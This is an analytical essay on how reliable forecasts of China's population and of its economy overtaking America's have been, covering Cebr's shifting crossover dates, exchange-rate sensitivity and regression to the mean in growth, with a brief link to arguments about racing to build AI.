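Forecasters relied partly on surveys that asked women how many children they wanted, and many women wanted more than they went on to have. In a 2014 survey, 79 percent of women of childbearing age with rural registration wanted a second child, but under 12 percent had a definite plan to have one. Among women with urban registration, the figures were 36 and 4 percent. The figures come from Wang Guangzhou of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose work for the family planning ministry is covered in Huanqiu's *专家:预计2028年人口将达峰值 不会超14.5亿*. Wang still expected 2.3 to 4.3 million extra births a year and a population peak in 2028.

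What couples had already done was better evidence. In late 2013 the government allowed a second child to any couple in which one partner was an only child. By May 2015 only 1.45 million of the 11 million eligible couples, or 13 percent, had applied. Zeng and Hesketh (2016), in *The effects of China's universal two-child policy*, reported this low uptake and warned that surveys tend to overstate fertility. They nevertheless assumed that the fertility rate would rise to 1.88 in 2017, and projected that the population would peak at 1.45 billion in 2029. They also projected a peak of 1.40 billion in 2023 if the one-child policy stayed in force. The actual population has followed this second projection much more closely, even though the government dropped the policy.

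The base data made the problem worse. The ministry thought the fertility rate had been between 1.54 and 1.64 since 2010, but the statistics bureau's yearbook put it at 1.05 for 2015. Many demographers believed that parents were hiding births to avoid fines, so they raised the official rate before projecting it forward. The nine sets start from rates of between 1.22 and 1.62 for 2010, when the census had found 1.18. The bureau's later revision suggests that the demographers were right to raise it somewhat. The UN now estimates that the rate reached 1.80 in 2017, as Wang Pei'an had forecast, and then dropped to 1.24 in 2020. The ministry's estimate was therefore defensible for a year or two, and its main mistake was to expect that level to last. Some couples had put off a second child until the rules changed, and after they had their babies, no similar group followed.

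The ministry also had reason to expect many births, since an agency that limits births has less to do if births fall on their own. In Caixin Global's *Population Think Tank Pulls Wool Over Policymakers' Eyes*, Huang Wenzheng, a critic of the birth limits, accused the ministry of overestimating population growth for decades. He pointed out that the research centre that assessed the data for policymakers had begun as part of the ministry. Official numbers were also partly targets. In a 2011 plan, the government promised to keep the population "within 1.39 billion" by 2015, and its draft plan five years later set out growth to about 1.42 billion, according to AFP's *China's population to grow 45 million by 2020* (2016).

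Incentives can't explain most of the error, though, because forecasters without the ministry's interests made it too. Wang, Ding and Wang, in *Influence of the implementation of the universal two-child policy on demographic structure*, forecast 1.50 billion people for 2025, about 95 million too many. The UN, which had no stake in China's birth limits, also forecast too many people. Nearly all the forecasters assumed that fertility would recover or at least hold steady. All nine sets of projections assumed a fertility rate of 1.40 or more for 2020, and Tsinghua and Nanjing raised their assumed rates specifically because the government had loosened the rules.

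A few people got the direction right early. In January 2017 the South China Morning Post's *China sees 1.3 million more new babies in 2016* reported an analyst's warning that a "chronic" fall in births would begin in 2018 and last for many years. Huang argued that the number of potential parents was bound to fall, because about 24 million children a year were born in China in the 1980s and early 1990s but only about 15 million a year from the late 1990s.

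### What is already settled

The same arithmetic makes some forecasts for the 2040s fairly safe. China's official working age is 16 to 59. Everyone in that group at the end of 2045 will have been born between 1986 and 2029, so only the births of 2026 to 2029 are still unknown. At the 2025 rate, those four years would add about 32 million people to a group of more than 600 million. Doubling births from 2027 onward would increase the working-age population of 2045 by less than 5 percent.

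The size of the decline can also be estimated already. In 2041, people born in 1981 will turn 60 and leave the working-age population. They numbered around 24 million at birth, though some will have died by then. The fewer than 8 million people born in 2025 will turn 16 and join it. The working-age population would therefore shrink by well over 10 million that year. In 2025 it shrank by 6.6 million to 851 million, according to *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

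These numbers contain some error. The census revision raised the count of births in the 2010s by around 6 percent, and some demographers doubt the census as well. An error of that size doesn't change the direction of the trend, though. The official plan of 2017 was badly wrong about births but roughly right about ageing. It projected that a quarter of the population would be 60 or older by 2030. That age group grew by 13 million in 2025, and at that pace its share will reach 25 percent around the end of 2027, two or three years earlier than projected.

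Births can also be forecast a year or two ahead from the number of marriages, because most Chinese children have married parents. In early 2025, BOFIT's *China’s population continues to decline; birth rate remains low* (2025) predicted that births would fall that year, after marriages had fallen from 7.7 million in 2023 to 6.1 million in 2024. Births fell by 17 percent. In the first nine months of 2026, only 4.65 million couples married, the fewest for that period in 18 years, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026). This suggests that births will be low again in 2027.

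No comparable evidence exists for 2100, because most of the people who will be alive then, and many of their parents, have not been born yet.

### From an ageing China to a weaker China

The Daiwa analysts concluded that population trends make it almost certain that the United States will come out ahead of China in the long run. This inference is common, and the peaking-power thesis depends on a version of it. But the population gap in the analysts' own table narrows slowly. China had 4.1 times as many people as the United States in 2023. The UN's central projections put the ratio at 3.3 in 2050 and 1.5 in 2100. Combining the high and low variants for the two countries gives a range of 2.9 to 3.8 for 2050 and 0.7 to 3.1 for 2100. The American figures also assume net immigration of about a million people a year for the rest of the century, which depends on future governments.

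Ageing does strain the economy, and the strain comes sooner than the fall in total population. China had 3.9 people of working age for each person over 60 in 2016 and 2.6 in 2025. More of the country's income will have to go to pensions and care, leaving less for investment or the armed forces. Zeng and Hesketh cite an estimate that the large working-age population produced about 27 percent of China's GDP growth from 1982 to 2000. The age structure now slows growth, but by the same estimate almost three quarters of the earlier growth came from other sources, mostly from workers producing more.

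If the workforce shrank by 1 percent a year for twenty years while output per worker grew by 3 percent a year, the workforce would end up 18 percent smaller and the economy 48 percent larger. With a constant workforce, the economy would be 81 percent larger. Ageing on this scale slows growth considerably, but it shrinks the economy only if productivity growth falls below about 1 percent a year.

So far Chinese productivity has grown much faster than that, at least in the official statistics. Output per worker rose by 6.1 percent in 2025 while GDP rose by 5.0 percent, so China produced more with about 1 percent fewer workers. CSIS's *National Targets* gives 87,000 yuan per worker for 2015, and the bureau's figure for 2025 is 184,413 yuan. Part of that increase reflects different price bases, so the real gain is smaller than the apparent doubling. These figures also cover only past growth,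 and it is much harder to forecast whether China can keep it up.

Education is one reason to expect further gains. Bakhtizin (2026) argued in *As populations fall, nations that can tap human potential will succeed* that countries which build up skills and technology now will have a lasting advantage. In China, the people now retiring were children during the Cultural Revolution, which badly disrupted schooling, and the young people replacing them have had many more years of education. This gain will fade by the 2040s, when people born in the 1980s, who are much better educated than today's retirees, reach 60.

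The government can also get more work out of the people it has, and in 2025 it began raising the retirement age very gradually. Chinese factories made 773,000 industrial robots that year, 28 percent more than in 2024. Robots can replace welders more easily than nurses, and an older population needs more nurses, so robots will not make up for all the lost workers. But anyone who expects AI to do most mental work within a few years has little reason to think the number of workers in 2045 will decide which country is stronger.

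Births in China in 2016 were the highest since 2000, so the number of 18-year-olds will rise to a peak around 2034. By 2043 it will have fallen by more than half. Shortages of military recruits are therefore a problem for the 2040s, and give Chinese leaders no reason to hurry in the 2020s.

America's partners in the region are ageing too. BOFIT's comparison for 2024 puts the fertility rate at 1.22 in Japan, 0.86 in Taiwan and 0.73 in South Korea, compared with 1.01 in China. The UN expects China to lose 204 million people by 2054 and Japan to lose 21 million, which is a larger share of Japan's population.

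## Forecasts of when one economy will overtake another

An ageing workforce slows China's growth, but it doesn't settle whether or when China's economy will pass the American one. Forecasters have been trying to date this for more than twenty years, and before that they predicted when the Soviet Union and Japan would overtake the United States. Small changes in the inputs can move the predicted year by decades, though a single year that anyone can check looks precise.

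### The arithmetic of a crossover date

Let L be the GDP of the larger economy and S that of the smaller one, both in dollars, and suppose they grow at steady yearly rates a and b. If growth compounds continuously, after t years the larger economy has reached L × e^(at) and the smaller one S × e^(bt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Setting the two equal and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the waiting time:

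years to crossover = ln(L ÷ S) ÷ (b − a)

The top of the fraction measures how far behind the smaller economy is, and the bottom measures how fast it gains.

In its October forecasts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 2026 GDP at market exchange rates to be $32.64 trillion in the United States and $21.55 trillion in China (Voronoi, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy*, 2026). The ratio of US to Chinese GDP, L ÷ S, is therefore 1.515, and its natural logarithm is 0.415. If China's GDP in dollars grows two percentage points a year faster than America's, China overtakes the United States after 0.415 ÷ 0.02, or about 21 years, in 2047.

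| Growth difference (points a year) | Years to crossover, yuan at its 2026 rate | Yuan 20% higher | Yuan 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 47 | 104 |
| 1 | 42 | 23 | 52 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 | 26 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 17 |

The forecast crossover date becomes more sensitive to small changes in growth as the difference between the two growth rates shrinks. Cutting the difference from 3 points to 2.5 delays the crossover by less than three years, while cutting it from 1 point to 0.5 delays it by more than forty. At zero there is no crossover. So as China's growth slows towards the American rate, a forecast of the crossover year becomes less reliable, even if the growth forecast is good.

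The last two columns change only the exchange rate. If the yuan rose by 20 percent against the dollar, China's GDP in dollars would rise by 20 percent with no increase in output, and the wait at a two-point difference would fall from 21 years to 12. The yuan has moved on this scale before, rising by more than a third between 2005 and early 2014 and losing about 13 percent between early 2022 and late 2023.

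The growth rates in the formula are also in dollars, so they combine real growth (growth after inflation), the rise in domestic prices and the change in the currency. Figures from Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025), a yearly ranking by the London consultancy Centre for Economics and Business Research, show how much the last two can matter. Between 2020 and 2025 China's real output grew by about 30 percent and America's by about 18 percent. Yet at market exchange rates China's economy fell from 71 to 64 percent of the size of America's, because American prices rose by about a fifth while Chinese prices hardly rose and the yuan slipped. If prices in dollars had risen equally in both countries, China would have reached 78 percent.

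### The crossover that already happened

China's economy is already larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity (PPP). Its PPP lead for 2026 is $11.7 trillion, about the same size as the US lead of $11.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Statistics Times (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2025 data.

Economists still disagree about when the PPP crossover took place. In April 2014 an international price survey found that Chinese money went about 20 percent further at home than the previous survey had suggested. ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) explained that China might therefore take first place by the end of that year, about five years earlier than the IMF had predicted. The formula gives a similar shift of about four and a half years, which is ln(1.2), or 0.18, divided by a growth difference of 4 percentage points. In October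 2014 the IMF put China's economy at $17.6 trillion and that of the United States at $17.4 trillion. National Australia Bank's *China Economic Update* (2015) noted that, on some estimates, the United States had held first place since 1872.

Later data changed the estimated date of the PPP crossover again. In July 2023, *We forecast that China will be the world’s largest economy* (2023), by the consultancy Cebr, dated it to 2017, using the IMF's figures from that April. A month later, Cebr's *The Chinese economy* (2023) dated it to 2013. If economists can't date a past crossover to within four years, a forecast that gives an exact year for a future one is too precise. Nearly all the forecasts below use market exchange rates instead of PPP, though which measure better reflects a country's power is a separate question.

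### The Soviet Union and Japan

In the decades after the Second World War, many American students learned economics from Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics*, which included a chart projecting Soviet and American output. In the 1961 edition, the Soviet economy passed the American one in 1984 on favourable assumptions and in 1997 on less favourable ones. In the 1980 edition, the dates were 2002 and 2012. The projected crossover was therefore 23 to 36 years away in the 1961 edition and 22 to 32 years away in the edition published nineteen years later.

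Samuelson's chart was a projection, not a forecast. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one in 1961, it had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster to catch up by 1984, or about 2 points faster to catch up by 1997. The Soviet economy did grow fast in the 1950s, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated its output, adjusted for prices, at about 41 percent of America's in 1960, 43 percent in 1973 and 34 percent in 1990. By those estimates, it grew more than a percentage point a year slower than the American economy from 1973 to 1990. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

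In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn expected Japan's economy to draw level with America's around 2000. Japan's GDP was then about a fifth of America's at market exchange rates, so it had to grow more than 5 percentage points a year faster for thirty years. The forecast looked right for a long time. In 1995 Japan's GDP was more than 70 percent of America's, and it had grown about 5 points a year faster since 1970.

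The yen's rise against the dollar is enough by itself to explain that whole gain in Japan's share. A dollar bought 360 yen until 1971 and only about 94 on average in 1995. Japan stopped catching up when the yen stopped rising. By 2000 its economy was about half the size of America's, and on the IMF's October 2026 figures it is 13 percent of the size of America's.

### Dates for China since 2003

*Dreaming with BRICs* (2003), by Dominic Wilson and Roopa Purushothaman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is the best-known early forecast of when China's economy would overtake that of the United States. It projected the dollar GDP of Brazil, Russia, India and China to 2050 and had China passing the United States around 2040. It attributed about a third of the four countries' gains in dollar GDP to rising currencies. China's dollar GDP at first rose faster than projected, passing Japan's in 2010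 rather than around 2015. Goldman Sachs changed its date for China passing the United States to 2027 in 2007, then to about 2035 in December 2022.

By the late 2010s, forecasters expected China's economy to overtake America's by about 2030. In 2017 the consulting firm PwC projected that this would happen before 2030 at market exchange rates. In 2019 the Swiss bank UBS wrote that economists "all agree" on the overtaking and gave estimates from 2026 to 2030. To catch up by 2030, China's GDP in dollars would now have to grow more than 10 percentage points a year faster than America's for four years. That would require a very large rise in the yuan.

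In December 2020 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute in Tokyo, expected China's economy to pass that of the United States in 2028, helped by China's early recovery from the pandemic. A year later it moved the date to 2033. In December 2022 it no longer expected China to pass the United States by 2035, the last year of its forecast, and cited China's zero-Covid policy and American limits on chip exports. FXStreet (2024) reports that Wells Fargo, an American bank, began 2022 with a date of 2032 and has since delayed it more than once.

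The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes long-run scenarios to 2060, but it compares economies at PPP, by which China has already overtaken the United States. In the 2018 edition, China's share of world output peaked in the 2030s at a little over a quarter and then declined as India's rose, a change that crossover dates leave out.

### Cebr's yearly tables

Cebr has the best record for checking forecast accuracy, because nearly every December it has published a date for China's economy to overtake that of the United States, and it has publicly reviewed its past dates.

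| Issued | Year China passes the United States | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2028 | 15 |
| December 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
| December 2015 | 2029 | 14 |
| December 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| December 2017 | 2030 | 13 |
| December 2018 | 2032 | 14 |
| December 2019 | 2033 | 14 |
| December 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| December 2021 | 2030 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| August 2023 | during the 2030s | 7 to 16 |
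| December 2024 | 2057 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 2045 | 20 |

The forecast dates span 32 years. In 2013 the crossover was forecast to be 15 years away, and in 2025 it was forecast to be 20 years away. Only one of the dates has arrived. Cebr forecast in 2014 that China's economy would overtake America's in 2025, but that year it was 64 percent the size of America's. To overtake in 2028, the date Cebr gave in both 2013 and 2020, China's economy would now have to grow about 21 percentage points a year faster than America's.

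In 2013 Cebr forecast that China's economy would overtake the US economy in 2028, which it described as "much later than most previous predictions", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028* (2013). A year later Cebr moved the date to 2025, mainly because China had revised its statistics to count services better, adding an amount as large as Malaysia's economy. Malaysia's economy was about 3 percent the size of China's, and at the growth rates of the time an addition of that size would move the date by less than a year. Most of the three-year shift must have come from what Cebr called "some other revisions".

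Then Cebr postponed the date to 2029 because Chinese growth had slowed and the yuan had weakened. In December 2017 it gave America one more year in first place because President Trump's trade policy had done less damage than expected, according to the online magazine Inverse. A year later, Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2019* (2018) put the date at 2032. The Journal's *China expected to overtake US as world's largest economy by 2032* reported that Cebr thought the tariffs were slowing China while tax cuts lifted American growth. Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2020* moved the date to 2033.

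After the pandemic began, Cebr brought its forecast of the crossover forward by five years, to 2028, because China had contained the virus early and Cebr expected lasting damage in the West. It forecast that China would grow by 5.7 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and that American growth would settle at 1.9 percent from 2022 to 2024 (World Economic Forum, 2021). By Cebr's latest figures, China grew by about 5.4 percent a year, and American growth was 2.8 percent in 2024. Most of the error in the crossover date came from prices and the exchange rate, so the date was badly wrong even though the forecast of China's real growth was nearly right. On today's figures for 2020, a crossover in 2028 required China's dollar GDP to grow 4.3 percentage points a year faster than America's. From 2020 to 2025 it grew about 2 points a year slower.

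Cebr pushed back its forecast of when China's economy would overtake America's by two years in December 2021, as Reuters reported in *World economy to top $100 trillion in 2022 for first time* (2021), and by six more a year later. *World Economic League Table 2023* (2022) attributed the second delay to the zero-Covid policy and trade tensions, and a Cebr economist also pointed to the strength of the American economy and the dollar. Cebr also said that an attack on Taiwan could bring sanctions heavy enough that China might never overtake the United States. Exports to countries likely to retaliate made up about 15 percent of China's GDP.

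In the July 2023 article, Cebr extended the projection to the end of the century. China would lead from 2036 until 2057, when the United States, with a growing population, would pass it again. India would pass the United States by 2081. Cebr assumed that American GDP per person would grow by 1 percent a year in real terms, and that China's growth per person would slow from over 4 percent to 2 percent. It warned that small changes in these assumptions would alter the results substantially.

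The December 2024 edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* no longer forecast that China's economy would overtake that of the United States within fifteen years, and Cebr later said it expected this to happen in 2057. Within eighteen months, Cebr had given 2057 first as the year the United States would retake the lead from China, and then as the year China would take it for the first time.

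The December 2025 edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* moved its forecast of when China's economy will overtake that of the United States from 2057 to 2045. Cebr attributed the change mainly to a weaker long-term outlook for the United States, where it was worried about debt of 125 percent of GDP and a deficit above 7 percent. China's outlook had not improved much. A difference of less than one percentage point in yearly growth is enough to move the date by those twelve years.

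The 2045 date follows from Cebr's own table. China's economy reaches 91 percent of America's in 2040, after gaining about 1.9 points a year over the previous five years. At that rate, the remaining 9 points take about five more years. But in the same table, Chinese prices, measured in dollars, rise by about 39 percent between 2025 and 2040, while American prices rise by about 30 percent. That reverses the trend of the five years before 2025. If dollar prices rose equally in the two countries, the same real growth would put the crossover three or four years later.

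### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Wells Fargo's latest estimate of when China will become the largest economy is 2049, moved back from the early 2040s. In Action Forex's *China’s Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again*, which dates from early 2026 at the latest, the bank's economists attributed the delay to a population that the UN now expects to shrink faster, falling prices and heavy private debt. They separated the effect of growth from that of the currency, and also reported how the date changes under other assumptions.

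| Forecasts of growth and inflation | Assumption about the yuan | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's | rises 1% a year against the dollar | 2049 |
| Wells Fargo's | follows forward prices | 2038 |
| IMF's | follows forward prices | 2039 |
| IMF's, extended past its five-year limit | stays near its present level | never |

Forward prices are the rates at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later. They mostly reflect the gap between the two countries' interest rates, so they are a weak guide to where the yuan will go. If the yuan follows forward prices, switching from one institution's growth and inflation forecasts to the other's moves the crossover by one year. Changing the yuan's path moves the crossover by eleven years in one case and determines whether it happens at all in the other. Wells Fargo's economists call the currency the larger "swing factor".

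Another 2026 forecast gives a date near the same range. *World's largest economies*, published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu on 1 December, reports projections by a group called BRICS+ Thinking in which China passes the United States by 2050 with a GDP of $46.9 trillion. Cebr expects the US economy to exceed that before 2040, so the two forecasts must measure GDP in different dollars, and BRICS+ Thinking has probably adjusted for inflation. A German market commentary from October, *BIP-Vergleich zeigt* (2026), reported that new forecasts no longer show China catching up, which it attributed to exchange rates and AI.

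AI could delay the crossover or bring it forward. Cebr counts investment in AI among the main sources of American growth in 2025. If AI raised American growth by one point a year and did nothing for China, a two-point difference would shrink to one point and the wait would double from 21 years to 42. If China's factories gained more from AI than American offices did, the crossover would come sooner. None of these forecasters had evidence to settle which economy would gain more.

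The earliest current forecast has China's economy overtaking the US economy at market exchange rates in 2038, and the main estimates are 2045 or later. Aschenbrenner expects AGI around 2027, and Anthropic's scenarios are about 2028. An advocate who expects powerful AI this decade therefore can't also argue that China will have the larger economy at market exchange rates by then. At PPP, China has had the larger economy for about a decade, so that measure gives no new reason for urgency either. The prospect of China overtaking the US supports the case for racing only if powerful AI takes much longer to arrive than most advocates of racing expect.

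### Missing a crossover one year ahead

Even short-range forecasts of when one economy will overtake another can be unreliable when the two are nearly the same size. In October 2025 the IMF forecast that India's GDP would exceed Japan's in 2026, at $4.5 trillion to $4.46 trillion, according to figures reported by Коваленко in *World's largest economies in 2026*. A year later the IMF ranked Japan fourth for 2026, with a GDP of $4.34 trillion, and expected India to move ahead only in 2027.

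Cebr had been forecasting the date of the same event for more than a decade. Its 2013 forecast was 2028, its 2019 forecast 2034, its 2022 forecast 2032, its 2024 forecast 2025 and its 2025 forecast 2026. The first three dates were too late, and the last two were too early.

The IMF also expects Britain to pass Japan in 2027. Six months earlier, in April 2026, it had expected this in 2029. *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (张, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency, notes that Japanese media blamed weak growth and the falling yen. The IMF forecasts a 2027 GDP of $4.489 trillion for Britain and $4.468 trillion for Japan, a gap of about half a percent, so a slightly stronger yen would put Japan back ahead.

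The IMF doesn't try to predict such moves. In its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), it assumed that real effective exchange rates, which measure a currency's value against those of its trading partners after adjusting for inflation, would stay at their average for August 2026. Its dollar projections for later years therefore hold currencies nearly constant, and each new edition starts from more recent exchange rates. Cebr expected in 2015 that Germany would pass Japan during the 2030s, but the same weakness in the yen brought this forward to 2023.

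Data revisions can also change when a crossover is thought to have happened, or whether it happened at all. In December 2019 Cebr wrote that India had "decisively overtaken" Britain that year. Two years later it expected India to pass Britain in 2023, and in December 2022 it wrote that revised figures put the event in 2021. Cebr had also announced that Brazil's economy passed Britain's in 2011, which British newspapers reported. In 2014 it acknowledged that, on the revised data, Brazil had never passed Britain.

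The gap between the United States and China is now far too wide for a GDP revision to close, but a revision could change which economy is larger once they are close in size. If China's economy grows two percentage points faster than that of the United States, a 3 percent revision to China's GDP moves the crossover date by a year and a half, and a fall in the yuan like that of 2022 and 2023 moves it by about seven years. China could take first place, lose it when the dollar strengthens, and take it again several years later.

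## Why long-range growth forecasts miss

Crossover dates are very sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Forecasters routinely miss average growth by more than a percentage point, even over ten or twenty years, when good and bad years have time to cancel out.

### Fast growth rarely lasts

A country that has grown unusually fast for ten years will probably grow more slowly over the next ten. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by values closer to the average. Francis Galton noticed it in the 1880s, when he found that tall fathers tend to have children shorter than themselves, according to a 2015 IMF article. It happens whenever a result depends on both lasting and temporary causes. A decade of 8 percent growth usually takes some luck as well as good policy, and the luck seldom continues for another decade.

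In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the Harvard economists Pritchett and Summers measured the effect for whole economies. They calculated the growth of GDP per person in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, for 66 countries at the start and 142 by the end, and correlated each decade's growth rates with those of the next. A correlation of 1 would let a forecaster work out a country's next decade exactly from its last one, and a correlation of 0 would make the last decade useless for the forecast. The correlation was 0.34 to 0.36 for the earlier pairs of decades and 0.24 for the 1990s and 2000s, so one decade's growth explained only 6 to 13 percent of the differences between countries in the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was close to zero in one case and 0.15 in the other.

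Only about 30 percent of the gap between a country's growth rate and the world average is expected to carry over into the next decade. If the world average is 2 percent and a country has been growing at 8, the best guess for its next decade is about 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8 percent. For China, where GDP per person grew 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s, Pritchett and Summers also allowed for the recent tendency of poorer countries to grow faster. They forecast growth of 5.0 percent a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 percent for the decade after.

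| Assumption about China in 2014 | Growth per person, 2013–2023 | GDP in 2033, in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the 2000s continues | 9.7% a year | $60 trillion |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | $36 trillion |
| Typical regression to the mean | 5.0% | $21 trillion |
| Growth falls at once to the world average | 2.0% | $14 trillion |

China's official figures work out to growth of about 5.6 percent a year for 2013 to 2023, so the regression came closest, but it did less well on timing. Growth per person ran at about 6.4 percent in the first five years and 4.9 percent in the next five, which included the pandemic. Pritchett and Summers had used the IMF's 6.5 percent forecast for 2014 to 2018 as an example of too much faith in past growth, but it was almost exactly right. The regression's 3.3 percent for 2023 to 2033 also looks low so far. China grew by 5 percent in 2025, and in October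 the IMF cut its forecast for 2026 to 4.5 percent, according to The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026).

To see how booms end, Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. They counted only episodes of at least eight years, and the median lasted nine. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, about the world average. Brazil grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. China's episode, which began in 1977, was already the longest on record.

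They saw a real possibility of a sudden drop in China's growth, because it depended so much on officials' discretion and authoritarian rule. That hasn't happened. In *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?*, the economist Branko Milanovic puts three-year average growth per person at 10 percent twenty years ago, 7 percent ten years ago and just under 5 percent now, a steep but steady decline.

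### Optimism in official forecasts

The IMF forecasts growth twice a year for nearly all of its 190 member countries, up to five years ahead. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares the forecasts for 2004 to 2017 with actual growth. For forecasts of a single year's growth three to five years ahead, the typical error was about 1.8 percentage points in rich countries and a little over 2 points in emerging and low-income ones. (These are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) Most of the accuracy was lost within the first eighteen months, and forecasts for five years ahead were hardly worse than those for two years ahead.

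The IMF's forecasts for three to five years ahead also tended to be too high, by about half a percentage point of growth in the median country and by over a point in a quarter of countries. For close to half of all countries, a forecaster would have done better by assuming that growth would equal its past average. These results somewhat understate the IMF's errors, because Celasun and colleagues left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, along with years of war and major natural disaster. They did so to judge forecasting practice separately from bad luck, but people who rely on forecasts are affected by those years too.

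Growth forecasts become more optimistic the further ahead they extend. Ho and Mauro (2014), in *Growth: Now and Forever?*, studied forecasts of up to 20 years that IMF and World Bank staff had made to judge whether countries could sustain their debts. For a low-income country that had grown by 2.4 percent a year per person, staff typically forecast 3.1 percent for the next decade, while regression to the mean implied 2.0 percent. Many countries have a war or a banking crisis over twenty years, but Ho and Mauro suggest that forecasters seldom allow for one because nobody can say when it will come.

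The optimistic bias in growth forecasts is weaker for the countries most relevant to AI race arguments. It was smaller for large economies than for small ones, and the IMF's forecasts for emerging Asia were often too low. A critic therefore can't subtract half a point from any forecast of Chinese growth just because institutions tend to be optimistic.

### How wide the range should be

Most published projections to 2050 or later give a single path, or a few scenarios without probabilities. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) estimated probabilities from GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They smoothed out recessions and other swings shorter than about 15 years, then split each country's path into a growth path common to the whole world and the country's own position above or below that path. They let both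 drift as they had in the past and simulated many possible futures, as the UN does for population.

The 67 percent range for average US growth over the next 50 years is 0.6 to 2.7 percent a year. American GDP per person was about $60,000 in 2017. It would reach about $81,000 in 2067 at the bottom of the range and about $227,000 at the top, in 2017 dollars. The 90 percent ranges are typically 5 percentage points wide. In the model, China's growth slows to the world's rate, with a median of 1.9 percent a year over the next century.

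Müller and colleagues tested the method by withholding later data. When it used data only up to 1977, its ranges were too optimistic, and about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range over the following decades. For forecasts starting from 1987 or 1997, outcomes were spread across the predicted ranges about as expected.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) used a survey of experts and a statistical method to forecast growth, and the two produced similarly wide ranges. The median forecast for world growth per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The range within one standard deviation of the median, which covers about two-thirds of the possibilities, runs from a world 2.4 times as rich per person in 2100 as in 2010 to one 17 times as rich.

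### Disputed starting data

A forecaster also needs to know how large an economy is today and how fast it has been growing, and economists have disagreed about this for both of America's main rivals since 1945. Official Soviet statistics showed national income rising more than 80-fold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8 percent a year. In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigory Khanin argued in the Soviet magazine *Novy Mir* that the true increase was six- or sevenfold, a little over 3 percent a year. Factories had exaggerated their output and passed off price rises as better products, so inflation counted as growth. Western estimates of growth fell in between. The CIA put the Soviet economy at roughly half the size of America's in the 1980s, well above Maddison's later estimates.

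In China, local governments collect much of the data, and Beijing has long rewarded officials for meeting growth targets, so the national statistics bureau corrects their figures. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen and colleagues (2019) checked these corrections against value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate. They concluded that official figures had overstated growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2016. In *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026) found that their model of China's growth fits the official investment figures poorly after 2008 but fits Chen and colleagues' corrected series closely.

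If the correction is right, China's growth per person from 2013 to 2023 was closer to 5.1 percent a year than 5.6, and Pritchett and Summers's forecast was almost exactly right. Many economists think the official numbers are good enough, though. One defence, posted under Milanovic's article, is that household surveys more or less match the national accounts, even though local officials had reason to exaggerate. Estimates of China's yearly growth also differ by only a percentage point or two, whereas estimates of Soviet growth differed by nearly five.

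### What does persist

Rich countries' growth is much steadier than the world's. Pritchett and Summers show that someone who knew only Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth around that time could have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within about 1 percent. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or asiaphobia* (2014) called the example a red herring, because Denmark was already rich in 1910 and is therefore a poor guide to Asia's giants. Pritchett and Summers would agree with much of that, because Denmark's growth was already close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same answer. The East Asia Forum article makes a better point about China, whose output did not fall in any year through the Asian financial crisis and the crash of 2008, which few fast-growing countries have managed.

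Countries' relative incomes last even longer than their growth rates. Müller and colleagues estimate that half of a typical rich country's lead over the world average would remain after 300 years. It is therefore much safer to forecast that America will be rich in 2050 than to forecast how fast it will grow.

Pritchett and Summers found that about 44 percent of above-average growth carried over into the next decade, compared with 7 percent of below-average growth. Even using the higher figure, they projected growth of only about 5 percent a year for China.

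The strongest case for persistence is East Asia. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compared China from 1995, Korea from 1972, Taiwan from 1961 and Japan from 1950, when each had an income per person of about $3,100 in 2021 prices. Nearly 30 years later, China, Japan and Taiwan had almost the same income per person, and Korea was somewhat ahead. A forecaster in 1995 who treated China as another Taiwan would have expected the boom, while one who used only the world average would have missed it.

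The same comparison now points to a slowdown, because Japan, Korea and Taiwan all stopped catching up quickly with the United States as they neared the technological frontier. If China follows them, its total output will grow more slowly than America's by 2034, and its income per person will rise only from 30 percent of the American level in 2023 to about 38 percent in 2100. Milanovic gets a similar result by extending a trend line. China's income per person is growing at about 4.5 percent a year, against 2 percent for a typical country at its income level. If the present trend continues, that gap will close when China is about 50 percent richer than today, which would take about 13 years.

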